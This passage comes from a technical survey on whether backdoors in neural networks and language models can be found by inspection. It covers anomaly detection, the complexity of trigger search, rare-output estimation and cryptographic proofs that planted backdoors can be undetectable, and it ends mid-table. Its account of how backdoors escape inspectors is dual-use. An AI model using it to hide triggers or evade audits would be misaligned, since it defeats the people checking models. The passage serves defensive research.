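Nobody appears to have tested either alarm on a backdoor, but a related method shows that the general approach can work. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record the loss on a few trusted inputs and on the input being examined. If the model handles the examined input with the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, their losses tend to rise and fall together. The correlation is weaker for triggered inputs. In language models, the method detected several types of backdoor with an AUC of at least 0.98, including in models trained to make their activations look normal.

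Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a hidden mechanism must depend mostly on weights that can change without affecting ordinary outputs, since otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. Because changing these weights doesn't affect ordinary outputs, a decomposition on ordinary data leaves them unorganised. Their method avoids this problem by using the triggered input in its comparison. But since both this method and an alarm based on subcomponents need a triggered input, neither can show that a model is free of hidden mechanisms before anyone uses it.

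### Decomposing on broader data

The inspector could instead add more varied text to the decomposition dataset in the hope of including the trigger. This might work for short triggers. The four-layer model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, which gives about 2.5 billion possible pairs. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, enough to include every pair about five times if all pairs were equally common. Covering every sequence of three tokens once would take about 9,700 times as much text. Even if the dataset includes the trigger, a few appearances may be too few to shape a subcomponent.

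A better plan would be to use another method to choose the extra text. For example, Khilar's scan could supply likely trigger words, and the inspector could add prompts that contain them. But the scan often finds only part of the trigger, such as "ledger" from "Quartz ledger:", and prompts with only that part would not activate the backdoor.

Another option is to replace text with artificial activations, which could exercise every direction a matrix reads. But they would also exercise combinations that no text can produce, so many of the resulting parts might describe computations the model never performs.

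### A test with a planted backdoor

No published experiment seems to have planted a backdoor in a model, decomposed the model on data without the trigger, and then looked for the backdoor among the parts. The four-layer model would be a practical choice, because Bushnaq and colleagues have released their code and shown that a full decomposition is possible. Researchers would fine-tune one copy to produce a payload after a short phrase, and train a control copy on the same phrase with normal continuations. They would then decompose both models on text that contains the words of the phrase but never the whole phrase.

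To find which part of the decomposed model contains the backdoor, they would rebuild the backdoored model in three stages and measure the attack success rate at each. The first stage would include only the subcomponents used on ordinary text, the second would add the unused subcomponents, and the third would add the remainder of the weights. If the backdoor works at the first stage, the method has merged it into the subcomponents used on ordinary text. If it starts working only at a later stage, the group added at that stage contains the missing piece.

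If the missing piece is in the unused subcomponents, the next step is to find out how many of them the backdoor needs. If the hopeful argument is right, it needs only a handful, and removing them will stop the backdoor and change little else. The derivation above implies instead that the number will vary across random seeds and often be large.

A targeted decomposition on triggered prompts should show what the backdoor's subcomponents look like, and these could be compared with any found without the trigger. A close match is unlikely, because even two full decompositions of the same model had average similarities of only about 0.5 for their reading and writing directions.

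The most important measurement would be a blind search, in which an inspector who doesn't know the trigger ranks the unused subcomponents and the directions of L by how suspicious they look, in both the backdoored model and the control. Decomposition would have helped only if parts of the backdoor ranked near the top in the backdoored model and nothing similar did in the control. The researchers would need to repeat the search with several seeds and triggers, including triggers whose individual words are common and triggers whose words never appear in the data.

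The Gaperon models would make a good second test because their triggers are harmless and work up to 99% of the time. Researchers have already traced one of the circuits, which has three stages and passes through the last token of the trigger. But that circuit is in a model with eight billion parameters, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the largest demonstrations of parameter decomposition are on models with about 100 million parameters.

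## How hard it is to decide whether any input triggers a behaviour

Each method described so far can miss a backdoor, so finding nothing doesn't show that the model is clean. To rule out a backdoor, an inspector has to determine from the model's weights whether any input produces a given payload. The same kind of question arises in guaranteeing that a model always follows a rule, which, as *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) explains, means checking whether any input makes the model break the rule.

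Trying every input takes too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token triggers. At a million prompts per second, testing them all would take about ten billion years. Reading the weights can be much faster, as it was for the three-feature neuron, where the answer followed immediately from five numbers. But almost certainly no method is fast on every network.

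### A network built from a logic puzzle

The reason is that a small network can contain a problem that computer scientists already believe to be hard. In a satisfiability problem, several yes/no variables have to meet a list of conditions called clauses. The clause

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

holds if x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 or x₃ is 1. It fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. A formula is a list of such clauses, and the problem is to decide whether any choice of values makes them all hold.

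One neuron can detect that a clause has failed. For the clause above, it computes

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

which is 1 when the clause fails and 0 for the other seven combinations. Other clauses work the same way with a suitable offset. For example, (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1). Adding up these neurons for all the clauses gives u, the number of clauses that fail. A last neuron computes

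ReLU(1 − u)

which is 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. The network therefore fires on some input exactly when the formula has a solution, and that solution is the trigger.

With three variables, there are eight clauses that use all three, and each excludes a different one of the eight inputs. A network with all eight clauses never fires. If the neuron for (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) is removed, the network fires only on the input (0, 1, 0). An inspector can check this with a table of eight rows, but with 300 variables the table would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows.

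The inspector can read every clause from this network's weights and write down exactly what the network computes, but may still have no practical way to find out whether any input makes it fire. Even a perfect interpretation of a network's weights therefore does not always show whether a trigger exists.

### Theorems for ReLU networks and transformers

Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. A method is fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which they write as P ≠ NP.

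Katz and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that the trigger problem is also NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof. One gap arises because the inputs can be any real numbers. If all three inputs are 0.5, every clause neuron in the example returns 0, so even the network with all eight clauses fires. A correct proof has to force each input to be 0 or 1. This gap does not arise for language models, because a token is either in the prompt or not.

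The other gap was in checking a proposed trigger, which might have had too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange avoided this problem by guessing which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once those states are set, the network is a set of linear equations, and linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds a suitable input or shows that there isn't one. A computer can also solve small cases completely by checking every on/off pattern, of which a network with 20 ReLUs has at most about a million.

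Simplifying the network in other ways doesn't make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that it remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights can take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

The known results for transformers are worse. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits and accept or reject texts of any length. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that, for some transformers, every method needs memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size, whether or not P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption holds. Deciding whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts is equally hard, and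 an inspector comparing a suspect model with its base model faces a similar question. But real models have a maximum prompt length, so one run is enough to check a proposed trigger, and the problem is in NP again.

An inspector might also want to know how many inputs trigger a payload. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting them exactly is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of a Boolean formula. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows whether any such input exists.

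The same construction shows why it is hard to tell which parts of a network matter. Deleting the last neuron in the example leaves the output unchanged on every input only if the formula has no solution. Deciding whether even one neuron is safe to remove is therefore as hard as the original problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) finds that many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable, in some cases even when an approximate answer would do.

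### What verifiers can prove today

These theorems cover only the worst case, so they do not show that the problem is hard for a typical trained network or for the particular one an inspector has downloaded. The earlier neuron that subtracts 3.5 is an easy case, because one line of arithmetic shows that no input makes it fire.

Programs called verifiers extend this kind of argument to whole networks. They compute, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. These ranges are often too wide, because the verifier ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but from the separate ranges the verifier can only establish that it lies between −1 and 1. A verifier can narrow the ranges by treating "this ReLU is on" and "this ReLU is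 off" as separate cases. Each split can double the work, so the total work can again grow exponentially.

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose networks have 300 ReLUs each, about ten times the size earlier methods could handle. The field now holds a yearly competition, which in 2022 introduced problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of test problems, nine of them in an extended track.

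However, the property the verifier has to prove matters more than the network's size. For that classifier, the verifier had to show that the label stays the same when an attacker slightly changes any of the pixels in one given image. These changes cover only a small region around a known input, where most ReLUs may never switch. An inspector looking for a backdoor has to cover every input, including images with a sticker that no one has thought of. A proof about small changes to a thousand clean images would not rule out a backdoor triggered by such a sticker.

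Language models add two more difficulties. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few researchers have worked on verifying transformers, and the studies it lists again concern small changes to an input. The inspector also has to state the payload precisely. It is easy to write "the next token is never X" as a set of inequalities, but hard to do the same for "the code is never insecure".

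### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

An inspector who understands how a network works may be able to give a much shorter proof than a verifier, which doesn't use that understanding. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on one-layer transformers with attention but no MLP, whose task is to output the largest of several input numbers.

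Suppose a list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values. The most direct way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists. Now suppose the inspector has found that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. In a one-layer model, attention depends only on the last number and the number it attends to. The inspector can therefore confirm the claim about attention by checking, for each possible last number, that larger numbers get more attention than smaller ones. That takes about 64³, or 262,000, comparisons. The researchers found that a better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs. The proofs also tested that understanding, because a wrong explanation gives a poor guarantee.

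The main obstacle was small errors that follow no pattern. An explanation never accounts for the weights exactly, and a proof must allow for everything the explanation leaves out combining in the worst way. If 10,000 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.001 at random, their total is typically about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 10, which may be larger than the signal. Interference weights in a larger model would presumably cause the same problem on a far greater scale.

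These proofs also guarantee only a minimum accuracy, which would have to be 100% to rule out a backdoor. A model proven to be right on at least 99.9% of lists could still do anything on the other 17,000.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" suggests giving up worst-case guarantees and asking what the leftover terms would typically do. An inspector who accepts this can estimate how likely a random input is to produce the payload, instead of deciding whether any input does. It may be possible to approximate that probability even when an exact count of such inputs is impossible.

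Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare token. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict a network's behaviour from its internal structure. They took transformers with one, two and four layers and drew random prompts from eight simple distributions, such as sequences of Python tokens that end with a colon. For each pairing of model and distribution, they ran the model on about four billion prompts and chose 256 tokens that it produced between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once.

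Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws unusual prompts more often than normal and then corrects for this by weighting the results. Suppose the payload appears exactly when the first token is one that normally comes up once in a million prompts. The sampler could choose that token half the time and count each success as 0.000001 / 0.5, or two millionths. Half of the runs succeed, so the average is one millionth, the true probability. The methods choose which tokens to favour by using gradients that show how each token affects the target's score.

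Wu and Hilton's other approach works without any examples of the rare output. It records the model's last activations on random prompts and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the target token. It works well only if the two parts are also independent, which a lack of correlation does not guarantee.

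Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it has to find prompts that produce the rare output, so it fails when those prompts are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, but we can estimate the probability of that output as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the outputs as random.

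Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that in these comparisons Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real inspector would not have. They did this because importance sampling often returned exactly zero, for which their error measure is undefined. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse underestimating a risk is than overestimating it.

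They also introduce a new estimator that works out the probability of the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance of following the last. The estimator starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

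All these methods run the model, so they are not static inspection, and the researchers tested them on naturally rare outputs, not planted backdoors. A dormant circuit would probably be harder for these methods, because it adds exactly zero to the activations on ordinary prompts and so leaves nothing in the recorded vectors to extrapolate from. Gradients don't help either if the circuit's ReLU is off, because a small change to the input then has no effect on the circuit's output.

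The probabilities are also far smaller than those in Wu and Hilton's experiments. They suggest looking for hidden misbehaviour with a distribution of prompts so broad that it includes, however rarely, any input the model might receive in use. If that distribution consists of random five-token prompts, a single trigger has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. The rarest outputs in their experiments were about 300 trillion times more common. The definition of misbehaviour would also have to be strict enough that the model's behaviour never meets it by accident, or harmless mistakes would account for most of the estimated probability.

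### Estimating from the weights alone

ARC has since developed a method that needs no samples. The method, presented in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer transforms it. It describes the distribution at each layer by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances. Those two fully describe a normal distribution, and the higher cumulants describe how the real distribution departs from one.

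The three-feature neuron shows why those departures matter. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, the sum of the three has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The neuron fires when the sum exceeds 2.5, which is more than 14 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would put the probability of this at about 10⁻⁴⁶, but the true probability is one in a million. An estimator that used the features' independence would multiply their three probabilities and get exactly the right answer.

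Wu and colleagues tested their method on networks with random weights, where no such structure exists and a few cumulants describe the activations well. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. It did particularly well on rare events. With as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million to within 30%, and it outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

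The researchers leave trained networks and networks built by an adversary as open problems. The Alignment Research Center describes matching the accuracy of sampling as a challenging goal even for the models in *AlgZoo*, its collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) nevertheless believes that, for any type of network, some estimator can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided it is given a short explanation of the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. The estimator must be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not fully defined. The main rule is that it may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, if the dormant neuron outputs zero on 100,000 sampled inputs, a sampling estimate would be that it nearly always outputs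 zero, but a mechanistic estimator has to base that conclusion on the weights.

A method for finding backdoors has to do better than sampling inputs, which misses them. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose an explanation of a network shows that a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each met by one input in a million. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, while sampling until all three occur together would take about 10¹⁸.

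### The no-coincidence conjecture

This plan depends on there being an explanation to find. A network might never produce some output for a reason visible in its structure, or it might avoid that output on every input by coincidence. In 2025, ARC proposed the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a precise version of the claim that sufficiently extreme coincidences of this kind don't occur. The conjecture is about circuits of logic gates, not neural networks.

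A circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits is reversible if no two inputs give the same output. Such a circuit might have the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random scrambler, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, and the probability that none of them does would be about e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, 1,024 of them would be expected to give outputs that do too, and the probability that none does would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

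The conjecture is that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice and either accepts or rejects. Every circuit with the property has some advice that makes the program accept, but 99% of random circuits have none. In effect, the advice explains why the circuit never produces the forbidden output. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* notes that an earlier version, about circuits that output 1 on every input, was too easy because a program could meet the requirements by testing a few random inputs. In the current version, the forbidden output can be too rare for such tests to find.

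An inspector would like to use such a program to certify that a model has no trigger, but the program's accepting the model would not prove that. ARC's argument that the problem is hard helps to show why. For any formula with n variables, one can build a circuit that reads n bits as values for those variables. If the values satisfy the formula, the circuit changes nothing. Otherwise, it flips the last n bits, so that zeros become ones. This circuit has the no-zeros property exactly when the formula has no solution, and any solution acts as a trigger.

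The checking program must accept every such circuit whose formula has no solution. If it also rejected every one with a trigger, the advice would give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof that it has no solution. That would mean NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, any program that fits the conjecture must accept some circuits that contain a trigger. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are only a tiny share of random ones, but an attacker doesn't choose circuits at random.

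As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or disproof of the conjecture. ARC suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under one additional plausible assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In 2025, Dunbar and Aaronson proposed replacing reversible circuits with wide random neural networks, which would bring the conjecture closer to the models that inspectors examine.

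Even if good explanations always exist, finding them is a separate problem. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into usable advice. The researcher also argues that finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code shows nothing beyond what running it would. ARC therefore plans to watch a model during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, which an inspector can't do with a finished model downloaded from a stranger.

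ARC's executive director, who returned to the group in 2026, estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. *Returning to ARC* describes explanations as very likely to exist, but puts the chance that they can be found efficiently below 50%. According to the post, if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

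## What proofs of undetectable backdoors do and do not rule out

Deciding whether a network has a trigger is NP-complete, but this result does not show whether an attacker can deliberately produce a hard case. Cryptographers need to produce hard cases reliably, because an encryption scheme is useless if most of its keys are easy to break. Since 2022, researchers have used cryptographic assumptions to prove that a trainer can plant certain backdoors that no efficient detector can find. Each proof covers particular networks and a particular kind of attacker. Other theorems favour the defender under different assumptions.

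### Advantage, and three kinds of guarantee

A distinguisher is a program that examines a model and outputs either "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is

P(output "backdoored" for a backdoored model) − P(output "backdoored" for a clean model)

A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85, compared with 0 for guessing. On a test set that is half backdoored, a detector with an advantage of 0.01 is right 50.5% of the time.

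Both probabilities depend on how the models were produced, so a proof has to specify an honest training procedure. A model is "clean" if that procedure produced it. The same backdoor can be undetectable relative to one honest procedure and easy to detect relative to another.

The guarantees differ in what the distinguisher may use:

- Undetectable by queries (black-box): it can choose inputs and see the outputs, but can't see the weights.
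- Undetectable by efficient readers of the weights (white-box): it has every weight, but its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.
- Statistically undetectable: it has every weight and unlimited computation.

Cryptographers usually require that every efficient distinguisher have only a negligible advantage, which means the advantage must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as a size parameter n grows. Because this requirement only describes what happens as n grows, it doesn't limit the advantage for any particular network.

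A backdoor can be statistically undetectable only if clean models also have inputs that act like triggers. Otherwise, a distinguisher with unlimited computation could try every input and perfectly separate backdoored models from clean ones, because only the backdoored models would produce the payload.

### Which networks the theorems cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can detect by queries. They also proved that, in some networks with one hidden layer, a trainer who controls only the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor from efficient algorithms that read the weights.

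*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee against detection by weight reading to networks of any kind, provided that honest developers scramble their models before release. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended it to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that backdoors can be statistically undetectable in one class of deep networks.

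| Result | Networks | Hidden from | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | All | Queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Efficient weight readers | Certain lattice problems, or sparse PCA, are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, if honest models are obfuscated too | Efficient weight readers | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
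| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | Efficient weight readers | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Everyone, up to a small advantage | None for hiding; lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography needs them. The result that assumes only that they exist leaves the most for a weight reader to find. The added machinery may be visible in the file, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. But even someone who has read every weight can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An inspector could therefore establish that a backdoor exists, and even locate it, without learning a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026)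 reports that Draguns and colleagues obtained a similar guarantee for transformers in 2024.

The one-layer result hides the backdoor, but the backdoor may be of little use to an attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in the lattice-based version, someone without the secret key can efficiently do better than the person who holds it. Anyone who sees a single triggered input can also trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

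The obfuscation result assumes that the honest procedure also obfuscates its network. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour, and about the same size, was the original. The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated one, so it doesn't protect an attacker whose model is the only obfuscated one in a repository. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and their version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

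For pretrained classifiers, no honest procedure gives a known distribution of weights to compare a suspect model with. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define one by adding random noise to the pretrained weights, too little to change the classifier's answers. They argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy model because it does its job and has no planted trigger. But an inspector with the original model could reasonably be stricter, and reject the file without deciding whether it has a backdoor, if subtracting the original weights revealed noise that ordinary fine-tuning would not be expected to add. In the paper's experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, but the backdoor lowered the classifiers' accuracy by up to about eight percentage points.

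The statistical result covers an unusual kind of backdoor, which lets its owner take any input and produce a very different one that gets nearly the same output from the network. This might let a dangerous item pass as a harmless one. Clean networks of this class contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently, whereas the attacker knows how to find them in the backdoored network. The theorem requires that the layers after the first roughly preserve distances and that the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

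This backdoor leaves a faint trace. If the first layer turns n inputs into m outputs, a simple test on the overall size of its weights can tell backdoored models from clean ones with an advantage of roughly √(m/n), and no test can do much better. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, that is about 0.1, ignoring constant factors. An inspector could learn almost nothing from one model, but could reliably measure the difference across 400 backdoored models from the same trainer.

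### Sparse PCA as a statistics question

Suppose a statistician has 10,000 measurements from each of 10,000 people and must decide between two possibilities. Either every number is independent noise with variance 1, or 50 of the measurements share a weak common factor, which gives one particular combination of them a variance of 1.9. The statistician doesn't know which 50 measurements would be involved.

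In symbols, the task is to tell samples of N(0, I) from samples of N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is an unknown unit vector with only k nonzero entries. In this example, k = 50 and θ = 0.9.

If someone reveals v, the factor is easy to detect, because the variance along one fixed direction has a standard error of about 0.014, which puts 1.9 more than 60 standard errors above 1. Without v, ordinary principal component analysis fails. With as many measurements as people, pure noise always has some direction whose variance is close to 4, so 1.9 doesn't stand out. Checking every set of 50 measurements would find the factor, but there are about 3 × 10¹³⁵ sets.

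Cleverer methods might solve an example of this size. The assumption is that no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing as the numbers grow, if the factor is faint enough. In the proofs, the weights correspond to the measurements and the backdoor to the common factor, so an efficient detector for these backdoors would also solve the statistics problem.

### Whether the assumptions still stand

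Evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from an older problem called planted clique. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends, the largest group who are all friends with each other will have at most about 40 members. If someone then secretly makes 500 of the people all friends with each other, an exhaustive search would find them, but nobody knows an efficient way to find groups much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which is 1,000 here.

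*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reported in September that no efficient algorithm was known for planted cliques smaller than order √n. It lists several broad families of algorithms that researchers have evidence will fail. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) based a public-key encryption scheme partly on the conjecture, so cryptographers were still relying on it.

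Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that researchers had extensively examined the assumptions about lattice problems while standardising encryption meant to resist quantum computers. They also described indistinguishability obfuscation as resting on well-founded assumptions, although it remains far too slow for practical use.

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and a proof of any one would show that P ≠ NP. If someone found an efficient algorithm for sparse PCA, inspectors could use it on models released years earlier. The statistical guarantee would still hold, because it doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve.

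### A trigger that training can teach

The proofs assume an attacker who can choose the weights or the random numbers. Many real attackers only add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko argues that such an attacker can't get cryptographic protection, because poisoning installs a trigger by training the model to recognise it.

Suppose an attacker can use 10,000 labelled examples to train a model to produce the payload only on triggered inputs. The trained model is then a classifier for triggers, because whether it produces the payload shows whether an input is triggered. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally good classifier. A trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples would prevent this, but the attacker's own training would then fail too.

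A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept part of the trigger rule secret. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the defender's models classified 85% to 93% correctly. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models got about 50% right, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

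Kaneko says the theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not about detecting a backdoor, finding one working trigger or removing the behaviour. The main obstacle for an inspector is getting the labelled examples. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, an inspector would have to go through about ten billion prompts of ordinary traffic to collect 10,000 triggered ones.

An inspector can try to create the examples with trigger inversion. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. When the set had one or two strings, examples from trigger inversion worked as well as perfectly labelled ones. With three to eight strings, the inspector needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

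Khilar calls the token statistic an empirical instance of this argument. But Khilar's inspector has no triggered examples, so the theorem doesn't imply that the statistic will work. It also doesn't rule out Khilar's finding that a poisoner can suppress the statistic without giving anything up, because an attacker who controls the training code can use more than labels.

### Defence and learnability

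Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender sees one input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
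4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could make the clean and backdoored cases look the same.

With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC × ε, up to a constant factor, and never less than one half. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a type of function is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions of that type can produce every possible pattern of yes/no answers.

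The defence learns the function again from a small sample and checks whether the new version gives the same answer as the model on the suspicious input. Suppose the attacker changed the model's answers on a fraction ε of inputs, where ε is one in a million, and the VC dimension is 1,000. A sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of including any of the changed answers. If it includes none, all its answers come from the original function f, and the best learning method can predict f's answer on a random input with an error of at most about 1%. If the model then gives a different answer on the suspicious input, that is strong evidence of a trigger. Repeating the test with new samples and taking a vote makes the result more reliable.

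This optimal method takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a type of function, an efficient defence exists too. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for general logic circuits of reasonable size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network. This leaves open whether one works for the networks that ordinary training produces.

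Decision trees have a defence that requires no learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input until it reaches an answer at a leaf. Only about one random input in a billion reaches a given leaf 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million ends at any leaf that deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve a deep leaf, so the defender only has to check how deep the given input goes.

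Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer, much like noticing that the three-feature neuron has fired. The defence doesn't extend easily to other kinds of function. The paper gives a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, even though each combination of inputs to every gate occurs at least one time in eight. Checking the gates one by one for rare activity would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that almost never switches on, so a defender might have to reorganise a network before looking for anything unusual.

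### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an inspector can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. The methods only query the model, and they depend on a pattern in the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control.

For example, suppose the correct answer to x is always the last three digits of 3x, and a model gets this right except on a few planted inputs. To find the answer for 400 without asking about 400 directly, a user picks a random number, say 137, and asks about 137 and 537. The model returns 411 and 611, and the difference, 200, is the correct answer for 400. Each question on its own is a random number from 0 to 999, with larger sums wrapping round to 0. If the attacker changed one answer in 1,000, the chance that either question hits a changed answer is at most 2 in 1,000,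 and repeating this with other random numbers reduces the risk further.

The theorems cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and some others with a simple mathematical structure. In these functions, a rule relates the right output for one input to the right outputs for random other inputs. There is no comparable rule for requests to write computer code.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proposed a different remedy, which averages the model's outputs over many copies of the input, each with a little noise added. This works if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input and the trigger is a smaller change than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. They also proved that a trainer can make a network immune to further training, so further training is not a dependable remedy either.

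### Three models an inspector might face

| Argument | Main premises | Trained by a laboratory | Fine-tuned by a stranger | Disposition nobody planted |
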